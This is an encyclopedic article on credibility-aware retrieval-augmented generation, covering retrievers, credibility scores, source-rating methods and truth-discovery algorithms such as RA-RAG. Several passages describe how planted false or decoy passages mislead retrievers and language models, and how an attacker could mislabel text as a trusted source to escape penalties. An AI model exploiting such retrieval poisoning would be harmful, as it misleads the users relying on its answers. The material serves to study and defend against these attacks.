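# Credibility-aware retrieval-augmented generation

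## What credibility-aware retrieval-augmented generation is

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches passages for each question and gives them to a language model, so the model doesn't have to rely only on what it learned in training. Credibility-aware RAG adds another input, a score for how much the system should trust each passage. Ordinary RAG chooses passages by relevance, meaning how closely they match the question, and a false passage can match very well.

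The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives three reasons for retrieving text. Language models make up facts, sometimes even when their parameters hold the right ones. They have not seen private material such as medical records or company files, and their knowledge stops at the date of their training.

### From index to answer

Before anyone asks a question, the builder cuts the documents into passages of perhaps 100 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and stores them in an index. For keyword search, the index lists the passages that contain each word. For dense search, a neural network called an encoder turns each passage into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings.

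The retriever compares each question with the index. A keyword formula such as BM25 scores passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. A dense retriever embeds the question and takes the passages whose embeddings lie closest to it. Many systems run both and merge the results. In the fact-checking set-up of *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), a passage's score is the sum of 1/(60 + r) over the lists it appears in, where r is its rank counted from zero. A passage that comes tenth in both lists scores 2/69, about 0.029, so it ranks above one that comes first in one list and is missing from the other, which scores 1/60, about 0.017. That system keeps at most 40 candidates.

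A reranker then reads the question and each candidate together and scores the pair. This is more accurate than comparing two separate embeddings but far too slow for a whole collection, so it comes second. The system puts the few best passages into a prompt with the question and an instruction to answer from those passages, and the language model generates the answer.

All the scores in this chain depend only on the text of the question and the passage, not on who wrote the passage or whether it is true.

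### Why relevance cannot catch a false passage

Suppose a user asks who won the first Nobel Prize in Physics, a slightly different form of an example in *CrAM* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The collection holds three passages about this. Without "who", "the" and "in", the question has five words to match.

| Passage | True? | Question words it shares |
|---|---|---|
| The first Nobel Prize in Physics went to Wilhelm Röntgen. | Yes | 4 of 5 |
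| In 1901 Röntgen received the physics prize for his discovery of X-rays. | Yes | 2 of 5 |
| Albert Einstein won the first Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on light. | No | 5 of 5 |

A search that counts shared words ranks the false passage first because it contains "won", as the user's question does. A dense retriever can match "went to" with "won", which brings the Röntgen and Einstein sentences roughly level. But it has little basis for ranking one above the other, because the name determines which sentence is true and the question contains neither name. If the system keeps only the top two passages, the model receives one true statement and one false one, and the second passage supporting Röntgen is dropped.

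An encoder could know that Röntgen belongs with the first prize, since many retrievers started out as general language models. In *Fact or Facsimile?*, Wu, Zeng and Ding (2025) measured how much of that knowledge retrievers keep. They tested 12 retrievers and rerankers, along with the language models they were built from, by giving each the opening of a text and four continuations, one true and three with a single altered detail. The original language models picked the true one 60–70% of the time. The retrievers did so 25–35% of the time, when random guessing would get 25%. With 1,000 candidates instead of four, the best retriever fell from 33.3% to 26.6%. Rerankers sometimes did better than retrievers but stayed well below the original models. The test is harder than ordinary search, where wrong passages rarely differ from right ones by only a word or two, but a careful forger would produce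 such passages.

The follow-up, in which GPT-4.1 reworded the true continuations to look as unlike the opening as possible, deserves less weight. Accuracy dropped to around 30% on questions the systems had previously got right, but one would expect about the same from any reshuffle when the retriever was already close to guessing.

A passage's form also affects whether it is retrieved. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) found that dense retrievers favour short passages, literal matches, repeated names and material near the beginning. When the question was who publishes a certain video game, retrievers preferred a passage that repeated the game's title three times but did not name a publisher. When the researchers combined several of these features in one decoy, the retrievers chose the passage with the answer less than 10% of the time. These retrievers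 were smaller encoders than the ones Wu and colleagues tested.

False passages will therefore reach the language model, and the next question is whether the model can sort them out by itself. Most experiments on this report exact match, the share of questions for which the output matches a listed correct answer. Jurafsky and Martin's definition requires the two to be identical, while *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (Pan, Cao and colleagues, 2024) counts an output as correct if the listed answer appears anywhere in it. If the listed answer is "Wilhelm Röntgen", the output "Wilhelm Röntgen, in 1901" is wrong under the first rule and correct under the second. The same is true of an output that mentions both Wilhelm Röntgen and Albert Einstein without choosing between them, so the second rule can credit a model that hasn't resolved a conflict between passages.

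Deng and colleagues gave three language models four Wikipedia passages, then added one false news-style passage that GPT-3.5 had written to support a particular wrong answer. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the false passage lowered Llama3-8B's exact match score from 33.1% to 16.0%, below the 20.6% it scored with no passages. Llama2-13B also fell below its score without passages. Qwen1.5-7B's score dropped by as much but stayed slightly above its score without passages.

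Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, tested the same mix as the Nobel example, two correct passages and one false, and found a much smaller effect. The study used only questions that a model had answered correctly without retrieval, which left 74 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o gave up its correct answer on 37.8% of these when all three passages were correct and on 41.9% when one was false, a difference of three questions. Most of the damage came from retrieval itself, probably because an automatic search had picked the "correct" passages and some did not contain the answer. All the models in both experiments are far behind those of late 2026, so the results show that the failure happens but are a poor guide to how large it is in a current system.

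Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, had five experts review answers from an Icelandic public information service about the European Union, which ran on Google's Gemini models. In 65 of the 187 reviewed answers based on web search (35%), the experts flagged at least one cited source, almost always as untrustworthy or irrelevant. A flagged source does not mean the answer was wrong. But an answer's fluency and topical fit did not predict whether its sources were sound, so readers could not judge the sources from the prose.

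### The formal difference

Write x for the question, D = {d₁, …, dₙ} for the passages and y for the answer. Plain RAG computes

y = LM(x, D)

and credibility-aware RAG computes

y = LM(x, D, S), with S = {s₁, …, sₙ},

where sᵢ is the credibility score of passage dᵢ. Deng and colleagues state the aim as follows: the system should adjust the influence of each passage on y according to its score. In their version of the Nobel example the Röntgen passage has a score of 0.8 and the Einstein passage 0.1, and the answer should come out as Röntgen.

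The notation does not specify how S is used. Pan and colleagues use a narrower form in which each passage enters the prompt preceded by its label. Deng and colleagues allow any mechanism that combines the scores with the model. Under the broader definition, "LM" stands for the whole answering system, since some methods call the model several times and others use S to decide which passages to include in D. If all the scores are equal, S gives no basis for favouring one passage over another.

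Giving each passage one score is a convention, and builders can score larger or smaller units instead. A score given to a newspaper applies to each of its articles. *ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits passages into triples of subject, predicate and object and scores each triple. This might help with the Einstein passage, because Einstein did work on light and only the claim about the first prize is false.

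### Four things that papers call credibility

The same word covers quantities that can point in opposite directions for the same passage.

In some work, credibility means little more than relevance. Pan and colleagues' method, CAG, trains a model to use labels of high, medium and low credibility, but the labels in the training data came from a retriever's match scores. The Einstein passage would therefore be labeled highly credible.

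Credibility can also mean timeliness, measured by the time between a passage's publication and the question. In Pan and colleagues' benchmark, a passage loses one credibility level for each full period between the two dates, but never drops below "low". A language model sets the period, between one week and six months, by estimating how long news on that question stays current. If the levels run from 1 to 3 and the period is 30 days, a highly relevant article published 45 days before the question drops from 3 to 2.

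Source reliability is the probability that a publisher's statement on a question it covers is correct. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) lets the builder decide what counts as a source, from a news site down to a single social media account or one politician. A reliable source can easily be out of date. The Icelandic service also had a curated collection, which experts wrote between 2011 and 2013 and nobody had updated since. Reviewers flagged its articles only for being out of date.

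Deng and colleagues use credibility to mean the probability that a passage contains no misinformation, so it describes the passage rather than its publisher. A source with a reliability of 0.9 still gets one statement in ten wrong, and its reliability score doesn't show which one. Likewise, a careless blog may contain an accurate passage about Röntgen.

Papers often merge these quantities. Pan and colleagues label each passage with the lower of two levels, one for relevance and timeliness combined and one for the source. A "low" label can then mean that a passage is off topic, old, or from a bad source, and neither the model nor an auditor can tell the reason from the label. An auditor therefore has to find out what a system's scores measure before judging whether it resists falsehoods.

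### Where a score can act

The earliest point at which a system can use credibility is before the final ranking, either by dropping every passage below a threshold or by multiplying each passage's relevance by a trust factor. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) uses multiplication, with factors set by hand from 0.95 for peer-reviewed work down to 0.30 for AI-generated text. Neither method needs access to the language model, but the passages the system discards never reach the model, including any true passage with a bad score.

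A builder can instead put the score in the prompt, as a number or a word next to the passage it rates. This works with any model, including one available only through a company's API, but it relies on the model to act on the label. Pan and colleagues found that the models of their time, including ChatGPT, responded only weakly to such labels.

Training can strengthen a model's response to credibility labels. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Fine-tuning adjusts them slightly by continuing the training on a smaller collection of examples of one particular job. In CAG, the examples are questions with labelled passages, paired with explanations that take the labels into account. The builder needs computing power, suitable data and a model whose weights can be changed.

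Attention weights are the shares, summing to one, that a language model gives to earlier tokens as it processes a new one. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024), a US engineering college, show a model processing the word "it" and giving a large share to "animal", the noun that "it" refers to. A method can shrink the shares that go to a doubtful passage and rescale the rest, which is what CrAM does in selected parts of the model. The rescaling partly offsets the reduction. If the Einstein passage receives half the attention and a method halves that share, the passage still ends up with a third of the total (0.25 out of 0.75). Changing attention weights requires access to the model's internals, which in practice means using an open-weight model.

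The last point comes after generation. RA-RAG, the method of Hwang and colleagues, has the model generate a separate answer from each source, then takes a weighted majority vote, choosing the answer whose sources have the largest total weight. If sources weighted 0.8 and 0.6 support Röntgen and one weighted 0.1 supports Einstein, Röntgen wins by 1.4 to 0.1. With equal weights, this becomes an ordinary majority vote, and two sources with the same false answer would outvote one source with the correct answer. The method requires at least one call to the model for each source consulted.

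Jiang and colleagues divide the field more simply, into methods that train a behavior into the model and methods that steer the model with outside signals. They put CAG in the trained group, but CAG still needs a credibility label on each passage when it answers, and every method needs a source for its scores, wherever it applies them.

One question for all of these methods is where the score comes from. In their main experiment, Deng and colleagues gave each Wikipedia passage a score of 10 and each false passage a score of 1, which they could do because they had commissioned the false ones. Ideal scores like these show the best a mechanism can do. A working system has only estimated scores, produced without labels showing which passages are false.

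These methods can also do harm when the score is wrong. If the two scores in the Nobel example were swapped, every mechanism above would push the answer towards Einstein, whereas plain RAG would have treated the passages alike. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon warn that an attacker who knows how their system works could cause such an error deliberately, by labelling misleading text as a trusted type of source so that the penalty never applies.

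## Scoring sources with ratings, metadata and model judgments

The builder of a credibility score has to decide what to rate, what evidence to use, and how to turn that evidence into a number or level.

### What counts as a source

Systems usually score sources by web domain, because a program can read the domain from a passage's URL. *MIRAGE* (2026), a defence against misinformation for systems that write long answers, takes the domain from the URL or, failing that, searches the passage's text for one. If it finds none, it labels the source "unknown". Searching the text is risky, because whoever wrote the passage also chose any address in it.

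Rating a whole domain makes sense for a newspaper but works poorly for a platform where millions of people post under the same address. NewsGuard, which sells ratings of news sites, gives no score to large platforms such as Facebook, according to *The Role of Search Engines in the Amplification and Suppression of LGBTIQ+ Polarization* (2025).

For such material a builder can rate the account or the person speaking. Hwang and colleagues did this for two politicians and one account on X. The fact-checking site PolitiFact had judged about one in six of the first politician's claims true (64 of 388) and about three in five of the second's (63 of 104). These shares probably understate how often either politician is right, because PolitiFact picks claims that seem to need checking. If a newspaper quoted both politicians, a score for its domain would treat the two quotations alike. Rating individual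 people or accounts leaves a builder with less evidence on each source and almost no ready-made ratings.

### Human rating lists

Media Bias/Fact Check is an independent US website whose volunteers rate news organisations for bias and factual reporting and write a report on each. NewsGuard's journalists score over 10,000 domains from 0 to 100, and NewsGuard treats any domain below 60 as untrustworthy.

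*CrediBench* (Kondrup, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a dataset that merges six expert lists into one score for each of 11,520 domains. The lists measure different things, such as trust, bias and transparency, so the merged score is the weighted combination that captures most of the variation across them. *CrediBench* maps 45 to 51 million domains a month, so the experts have rated about one in 4,000.

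That ratio exaggerates the gap, because most domains rarely turn up in a search. A count in *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning* (Schlichtkrull, 2024) is closer to what a RAG system retrieves. It covers the first two Google results that disagreed on each of 20 questions about controversies or known misinformation. Media Bias/Fact Check had reports on 29 of these 40 sources, but 9 of the reports were incomplete or lacked crucial information, so only half the sources had a full report.

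Ratings from lists may also need converting to numbers. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) applied Media Bias/Fact Check to the sites that search engines cite, and 51% of the ratings were categories without full scores, so someone has to decide what number "mostly factual" stands for. *MIRAGE* uses hand-written rules instead of lists, assigning a weight between 0.20 and 0.90 based on part of a domain name or its ending.

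The domain weight has a deliberately small role there. A claim with n independent supporters earns ln(1 + n) points plus half the domain weight, so moving from the worst domain to the best adds at most 0.35, while the first supporter adds 0.69. The stated aim is that domain quality should never outweigh agreement, but the formula doesn't always achieve this. A third supporter adds only 0.29, so, leaving retrieval rank aside, a claim with two supporters on top-rated domains scores 1.55, while one with three on bottom-rated domains scores 1.49.

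Ratings become outdated between updates. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) used NewsGuard's scores from March 2025, which cannot reflect a site's change of ownership in April. A builder could accept only rated sources. However, Einarsson and colleagues note that a curated collection leaves some questions unanswered, though it lets a service trust its sources, while the open web has material of uneven quality on almost anything.

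### Written background checks

A media background check is a short text on a publisher's ownership, funding, political leaning and failed fact-checks, which can show what is wrong with a publisher when a rating of "mixed" can't. Schlichtkrull collected 6,709 of these checks from Media Bias/Fact Check and tested whether a language model could write them for publishers the site hasn't covered. GPT-3.5 drafted a check from the publisher's name. A program then ran seven fixed Google searches, a smaller model extracted answers from the results, and GPT-3.5 worked them into the draft one at a time.

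The main measure was fact recall, the share of facts in the human-written check that also appeared in the generated one. Recall was 22.7% from the name alone and 26.1% with search. The measure is noisy, since a human-written check compared with itself scores only 84.1%, but both results are still less than a third of that score.

*MEDIAREF* (Nichols, Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum, 2026) replaces the live searches, which cost money and return different results over time, with a fixed store of 21,921 web documents about 200 outlets. Across eight models, fact recall with the store ranged from 24.6% to 29.9%. Compared with running without it, the largest gain was about three points, for gpt-5-mini, and Mistral-7B did slightly worse. The store also includes the pages that the human-written checks cite, so a shortage of evidence is probably not the main problem. The models seem to lose much of the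 evidence between retrieval and writing. A fixed store makes experiments repeatable, but it goes out of date unless someone reruns the collection.

The generated checks were least informative for local outlets. Two of the authors graded 108 checks, and 71% of those for the 34 local outlets in the sample scored at most 1 out of 3 for informativeness. One check reported that there was no public record of *The Jackson Sun* failing a fact-check, which would be true of both a careful newspaper and one that nobody has examined.

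Some evidence suggests that even limited checks help. In Schlichtkrull's study, GPT-4 answered questions from a single document, with and without a generated check on its publisher, and 11 researchers compared the answers. They preferred the version with the check in 165 of 220 comparisons and the other in 26, and they found it less misleading (1.57 against 2.58 on a five-point scale). The study didn't score the answers for correctness, although half of its questions came from claims that fact-checkers had already refuted. It therefore shows only that specialists preferred the answers written with a check.

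Schlichtkrull also argues that generated background checks have a problem in principle, because they draw on web pages or the model's memory, which may be wrong. Each check therefore needs its own check, until one relies on something the user already trusts.

### Links between sites, and what a site publishes

Link-based authority scores need no human raters. PageRank, the best-known version, gives a page a high score when other high-scoring pages link to it, and a program can compute it for the whole web. But it measures prominence rather than credibility, and it responds slowly to new sites. *AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) gives examples of official sites that score badly because few others link to them, such as that of the education department of Xinjiang, China, which gets 2 on a scale from 0 to 9. A respected academic blog on a narrow subject may rank below a general news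 aggregator for the same reason.

Links predict credibility better when combined with other signals. Kondrup and colleagues trained a model on links, page text and month-to-month changes to predict the merged expert score, which runs from 0 to 1. Its average error was 0.107, compared with 0.162 for earlier methods. Rebuilding the scores monthly keeps them current but requires processing over a billion links and more than 100 GB of text each time. Kondrup and colleagues also report a rise from 56% to 85% in separating credible domains from the rest, but this result is less relevant here because nearly all of the 662,575 labels behind it come from phishing datasets, and a site that doesn't phish can still publish false information.

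A new site has no reputation and perhaps no links, but it can be rated from its articles. Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, rated 300 domains this way, with the domain names hidden. Llama-3.3-70B judged whether each article was true (checked against Google results), propagandistic, politically biased or deceptively titled. Articles from the site's most recent year counted fully, those from the year before counted half, and those from the year before that counted a third. This weighting lets the rating reflect a recent decline in a site's standards.

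The researchers then predicted the factual-reporting level that Media Bias/Fact Check assigns to each site. Accuracy was 90% when all articles counted equally and 95% with the weighting, but the difference was only five domains, with nine misclassified without the weighting and four with it. With about 84 articles per domain and four judgments on each, rating one publisher takes over 300 model calls.

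### Publication date and CAG's scoring rule

The date of a single passage is the cheapest signal, and Pan and colleagues build it into the scoring rule for their benchmark. The rule uses three levels, with 3 the highest:

rt = max(R − floor(T / threshold), 1)

Cred = min(rt, S)

R is the passage's relevance level, T its age when the user asks the question, and S the level of its source. "Floor" means rounding down. The first line is the age penalty described in the previous section, and the second caps the result at the source level.

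Take a highly relevant passage (R = 3) from a top source (S = 3), published 70 days before the question, with a threshold of 30 days. Dividing 70 by 30 gives 2.33, which rounds down to 2. Then rt = 3 − 2 = 1, and Cred = min(1, 3) = 1, the lowest level. Small changes to the inputs move the result a long way:

| R | Age in days | Threshold in days | S | rt | Cred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70 | 30 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
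| 3 | 59 | 30 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 70 | 90 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 30 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The choice of threshold can matter as much as the quality of the source. A language model chooses the threshold from five options, the longest of which is six months. It chooses three times for each question, and the majority choice is used. One benchmark question is which food product a company had recently recalled. Reports from November 2023 about chicken nuggets get a high label, and reports of similar-sized recalls in 2019 get a low one, as a reader would want.

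The same rule would do badly on the Nobel question from the previous section. Since no threshold exceeds six months, any passage more than about a year old falls to the lowest level, including a correct one about Röntgen. Pan and colleagues avoid this by applying the date only to time-sensitive questions, and anyone who reuses the formula needs the same restriction.

The formula also doesn't specify how to set S. In the misinformation part of the benchmark, articles from established news sites got a high S and fake articles written by language models got a low one. These scores are ideal, so the experiments don't show how the rule performs when S comes from a rating list or a model.

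### Asking a model to rate a publisher

A language model has read a great deal about well-known publishers, so a builder can simply ask it for a score. *AuthorityBench* tests this in three ways:

- DomainAuth has 10,000 web domains, with PageRank as the correct answer.
- EntityAuth has 22,000 basketball players, films and songs, and the correct answer depends on how many language editions of Wikipedia have a page on each.
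- RAGAuth has 120 yes/no questions on subjects such as medicine and current affairs, each with ten web documents.

Yao and colleagues tested three Qwen3 models (8, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and two Llama models (8 billion parameters each), all small by 2026 standards. The models rated items one at a time, in pairs or in lists of up to ten.

For domains, the highest Spearman correlation was 0.75, from Qwen3-32B scoring domains in pairs. Spearman correlation compares two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Scoring a whole list in one call gave 0.74 with far less computation. Showing the models text from each site usually made their scores worse. Llama-3-8B's correlation in list scoring fell from 0.66 to 0.27, perhaps because long extracts shifted its judgments towards writing style. Text did help when Qwen3-32B had to choose between two domains with nearly equal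 PageRank. It agreed with PageRank 73% of the time with text, but only 37% of the time from the names alone, which is below the 50% expected by chance.

Agreement with PageRank is hard to interpret. Models gave government and university domains scores of 8 or 9 where PageRank averaged under 6, and the researchers count this in the models' favour because only official bodies can register those addresses. They also found that models overrated social media platforms, apparently because the brands are famous, and they count this difference against the models. Both interpretations are sensible, but they mean that PageRank is not really the standard for judging the models' scores.

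In the more direct RAGAuth test, each model scored the ten documents and then answered from the top few. The authority score used only the web address.

| Model | No filter | Top 3 by relevance | Top 3 by usefulness | Top 3 by authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.3% | 51.7% | 58.3% | 69.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.3% | 45.0% | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.0% | 58.3% | 63.3% | 68.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 50.8% | 41.7% | 52.5% | 64.2% |
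| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5% | 55.0% | 48.3% | 71.8% |

Filtering by authority scored 13 to 17 points higher than no filtering, on questions where guessing gets about half right. The set-up favours filtering because the researchers deliberately mixed documents from high- and low-PageRank sites on topics prone to misinformation. An ordinary search would probably return a less polarised set.

Other evidence suggests that models are better at rating famous publishers than lesser-known ones. In *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), a model's built-in view of news brands correlated at 0.88 with Media Bias/Fact Check, but the test covered only eight brands and the confidence interval ran from 0.26 to 1.00. Eldifrawi and colleagues cite a broader audit by Yang and Menczer, in which nine models rated domains by name and their ratings correlated at about 0.50 with those of human experts. Larger models tended to refuse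 to rate lesser-known sources, and smaller ones made more mistakes. The models agreed much more closely with one another (0.79) than with the experts, so averaging their ratings would leave many shared errors in place.

### Asking a model to rate a passage

The model can also judge each retrieved passage as it comes in. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) tried this in a side experiment on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to attract popular misconceptions. Its main method has a model answer from ten Google results, splits the answer into claims, and labels each result as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each claim. The model then sees the conflicts and answers again. This raised the accuracy of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, from 82.60% to 85.03%. Having a model first assess how trustworthy each document was brought accuracy to 85.19%, a further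 gain of about one question in 600, which is too small to distinguish from noise.

Two things may explain the contrast with RAGAuth. Google's ranking already takes links into account, so its first ten results may have included few bad sources to catch. The judge may also have the same weaknesses as the model it is meant to help. Liu and colleagues report a case in which a model correctly answered that chewing gum is not itself illegal in Singapore, then changed its answer because "multiple authoritative documents" supposedly stated otherwise. Hwang and colleagues object more generally that RAG exists to make up for gaps in a model's knowledge, so using that knowledge to decide which passages to believe undermines the purpose.

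### Reputation and reliability

Hwang and colleagues' second objection is that a source's reputation may not match its reliability, and many sources have no clear reputation. They were criticizing CAG's source labels, but the objection applies to every signal above except the date. A publisher's average rating can also hide the topics on which it is unreliable. Schlichtkrull found background checks that warned a source was untrustworthy on one topic, such as health care or the politics of Quebec.

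Pan and colleagues chose three credibility levels over finer scores partly for "fault tolerance", meaning that a small error in the underlying score often leaves the level unchanged. They also tested four models that had no training on credibility labels, across four datasets, and scores from 0 to 9 gave lower accuracy than the three levels in 12 of 16 cases. This supports coarse labels for such models, but it doesn't test tolerance to wrong ones. An error that does cross a boundary shifts the label by a whole level. When the researchers replaced their retriever's labels with ideal ones, CAG-7B's exact match rose by 14.4 points on average over three datasets, so labelling errors clearly still reduce performance.

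Levels are even less useful for obscure sources, because an unrated source has to be given a default level. If the default is low, *The Jackson Sun* ranks with known fabricators, and if it is medium or high, a site registered yesterday ranks with an established newspaper. CAG reduces the harm of a low default by leaving low-rated passages in the prompt. Hwang and colleagues would avoid the default by estimating reliability from how often sources agree, which works only where several sources cover the same questions.

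### The signals compared

The last column is based on how each signal works, not on attack experiments. None of the signals helps if an attacker can make a text appear to come from a trusted source.

| Signal | Coverage | Cost | Ease of manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating list | Roughly 7,000 to 12,000 publishers, mostly news | Expert or volunteer labour, sometimes a licence fee | Hard to change a rating; easier to buy a site that already has a good one |
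| Generated background check | Any named outlet, but thin on local ones | Searches and several model calls per outlet | Moderate: a publisher can plant flattering pages about itself |
| Link-based authority | Tens of millions of domains; weak on new ones | Cheap per site once someone has processed the web's links | Moderate: links are for sale |
| Rating from a site's articles | Any site with enough articles | Hundreds of model calls per site | Moderate: a site can publish harmless articles to build up a record |
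| Publication date | Any dated passage; no information about truth | Almost nothing | Very easy where publishers state their own dates |
| Model rating from the name | Famous publishers; larger models may refuse others | One short call for a list of sources | Moderate: a familiar-sounding name may be enough |
| Model rating from the text | Any passage | At least one call per question | Easy: the attacker writes the text being judged |

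## Estimating source reliability from agreement between sources

A system can estimate source reliability from agreement between sources instead of using a rating list. A source is probably reliable if other sources usually give the same answers. Database researchers have worked on this idea for years under the name truth discovery, and RAG researchers have recently taken it up.

### Estimating truth and reliability in turn

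A source is reliable if its claims are true, and a claim is probably true if reliable sources make it. Both reliability and truth are unknown at the start, so truth-discovery algorithms guess one, use it to estimate the other, and alternate until the estimates stop changing.

Dawid and Skene published an early statistical version of this approach in 1979, to estimate the error rates of clinicians who recorded different answers about the same patients. Yin, Han and Yu applied it to websites that gave conflicting information in *Truth discovery with multiple conflicting information providers on the web* (2007), with an algorithm called TruthFinder. For example, the online bookshop Powell's Books listed one author for *Rapid Contextual Design*, while Barnes & Noble listed three.

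TruthFinder computes the confidence in a claim as the probability that at least one of the sources supporting it is right, which ignores the sources that disagree. Suppose two sources with a reliability of 0.8 say that Röntgen won the first physics prize, and two others with the same reliability say Einstein. Each answer gets a confidence of 1 − 0.2², or 0.96. TruthFinder needs a correction factor to lower such values.

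*Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) takes into account the sources that disagree with an answer. Its model, ACCU, assumes that each question has one right answer and n equally likely wrong ones. A source with accuracy A gives the right answer with probability A and any particular wrong one with probability (1 − A)/n. Each source that supports an answer multiplies the odds of that answer by nA/(1 − A). If n is 10, a source with an accuracy of 0.8 contributes a factor of 40, and one with 0.5 a factor of 10. Two sources at 0.5 that agree outweigh one at 0.8, by 100 to 40, because two independent sources rarely choose the same wrong answer out of ten.

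Leaving copying aside for now, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Give every source the same accuracy, such as 0.8.
2. Compute the probability of each answer to each question.
3. Set each source's accuracy to the average probability of the answers it gave.
4. Go back to step 2 until the accuracies stop changing.

In *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015), Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google applied a version of this to 2.8 billion facts that programs had extracted from web pages, and estimated the accuracy of 119 million pages. More than a billion pages yielded only one fact each, so the researchers pooled pages with too little evidence with others from the same site.

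They also found that the extraction programs made far more mistakes than the pages did. In one example, four pages give Barack Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan, and two don't mention it. Five programs read the eight pages, with errors, and produce 12 votes for each nationality. An algorithm that assumed the votes matched the pages would count the programs' misreadings as errors in accurate pages, so the 2015 model estimates the error rates of the programs and the pages separately. RAG has the same problem because the language model can report something that isn't in the passage it reads.

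### RA-RAG's estimation loop

Hwang and colleagues adapted a simpler method, which other researchers had designed for combining the answers of crowd workers. Before RA-RAG goes into use, it needs a set of checking questions, written from the sources' own passages. If a passage states that 5G networks cause COVID-19, the question is what causes COVID-19. As in normal use, the language model answers each question from one source at a time. A smaller model groups answers that mean the same thing. With N sources, the loop is:

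1. Give every source a weight vᵢ of 1.
2. For each question, choose the answer whose supporters have the largest total weight.
3. Divide the number of questions on which source i gave the winning answer by the number it answered at all. This is its estimated reliability, wᵢ.
4. Set vᵢ = N·wᵢ − 1 and go back to step 2, until the weights settle or the loop reaches a limit on rounds.

A source that answers 50 of 200 questions and matches the winning answer on 40 gets a reliability of 0.8, with no penalty for the 150 it didn't cover. The rescaling in step 4 widens the gaps between sources, so with nine sources, reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.3 become weights of 6.2 and 1.7. The weight reaches zero at a reliability of 1/N, the score expected from picking at random among N answers.

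N is a rough substitute for the number of possible answers, as Hwang and colleagues partly acknowledge when they note that it can be capped. Yes/no questions have only two possible answers, so a source that is right half the time should get a weight of zero. With 20 sources, one that is right on only 30% of yes/no questions would get a weight of 5, although the opposite of its answer would be right 70% of the time.

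Step 3 leaves "I don't know" answers out of the count, so the loop also depends on the model giving that answer when a source's passages are irrelevant. Language models often answer from memory instead, and the source then gets credit or blame for a claim its passages don't contain. Hwang and colleagues therefore use AlignScore, a model that rates how well a text supports a statement, and replace any answer that scores below 0.1 against the source's passages with "I don't know".

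In a test with Llama3-8B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the filter raised the share of "I don't know" answers from 51% to 91% when the passages were irrelevant. Without the filter, the model had answered 26% of those questions correctly from memory. When the passages were accurate, the filter lowered the share of correct answers only slightly, from 96.4% to 94.3%. It did almost nothing about false passages, and it shouldn't, because a false passage does support the false answer.

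In a harder test, four mostly false sources covered few questions and one reliable source covered more. RA-RAG's accuracy was 0.537 with the filter and 0.490 without it, compared with 0.541 when the researchers supplied the true reliabilities. Without the filter, RA-RAG gave the four unreliable sources too much weight. This is to be expected, since the same model filled their gaps from its own memory, which made them appear to agree.

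### The test on real speakers

Hwang and colleagues then estimated the reliability of the two politicians described earlier and of an account on X that posts breaking news. For each claim, they retrieved the top 20 results from Google News and had GPT-4o-mini answer whether the claim was true. They took the politicians' true reliability from PolitiFact's verdicts and checked the X account's 244 posts by hand against fact-checking sites. The last column below shows how many verdicts would be right if a program always gave the more common verdict.

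| Source | Claims | Estimated reliability | True reliability | Verdicts correct | Always the common verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First politician | 388 | 0.175 | 0.165 | 94.9% | 83.5% |
| Second politician | 104 | 0.539 | 0.606 | 93.2% | 60.6% |
| X account | 244 | 0.660 | 0.738 | 79.5% | 73.8% |

The estimates rank the three sources correctly and are off by at most 0.08. The verdicts on the second politician's claims are the most impressive, since guessing would have done badly there. For the X account, the method barely beat labeling every claim true, which Hwang and colleagues attribute to the lack of other coverage of recent news. The politicians' claims may also have been unusually easy to check, because a news search could return PolitiFact's own verdict or an article quoting it.

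The researchers also resampled each source's claims so that the share of true claims ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. For the X account, the estimated and true reliabilities correlated at 0.991. This high correlation does not show that the estimates are accurate. If the method judges true claims correctly at one fixed rate and false claims at another, its estimate will rise in a straight line with the share of true claims, and the correlation will be close to 1 even if every estimate is biased.

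Hwang and colleagues list two limits. Specialised topics have too few sources for cross-checking. The reliability estimates are also updated only at each run, so a reliable account that is hacked would keep its good score until the next run.

### Five sources and four questions

A small example shows what the loop depends on. Sources A and B answer all four questions correctly. Sources C, D and E get only the fourth question right, so each has a true reliability of 1/4.

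Suppose first that C, D and E make different mistakes. On each of the first three questions, the right answer gets two votes and three wrong answers get one each. The right answer wins every time, so A and B score 1 and the others score 1/4, and these scores are correct.

Now suppose that C, D and E give the same wrong answer on each of those three questions, so it wins by three votes to two. A and B match the winner only on the fourth question and score 1/4, while C, D and E score 1. The rescaling gives A and B a weight of 5 × 1/4 − 1 = 0.25 and the others a weight of 4. In the second round the wrong answers win by 12 to 0.5, and nothing changes after that. The loop therefore gives the less accurate sources more weight, and the wrong answers win by a wider margin than they would in a plain majority vote.

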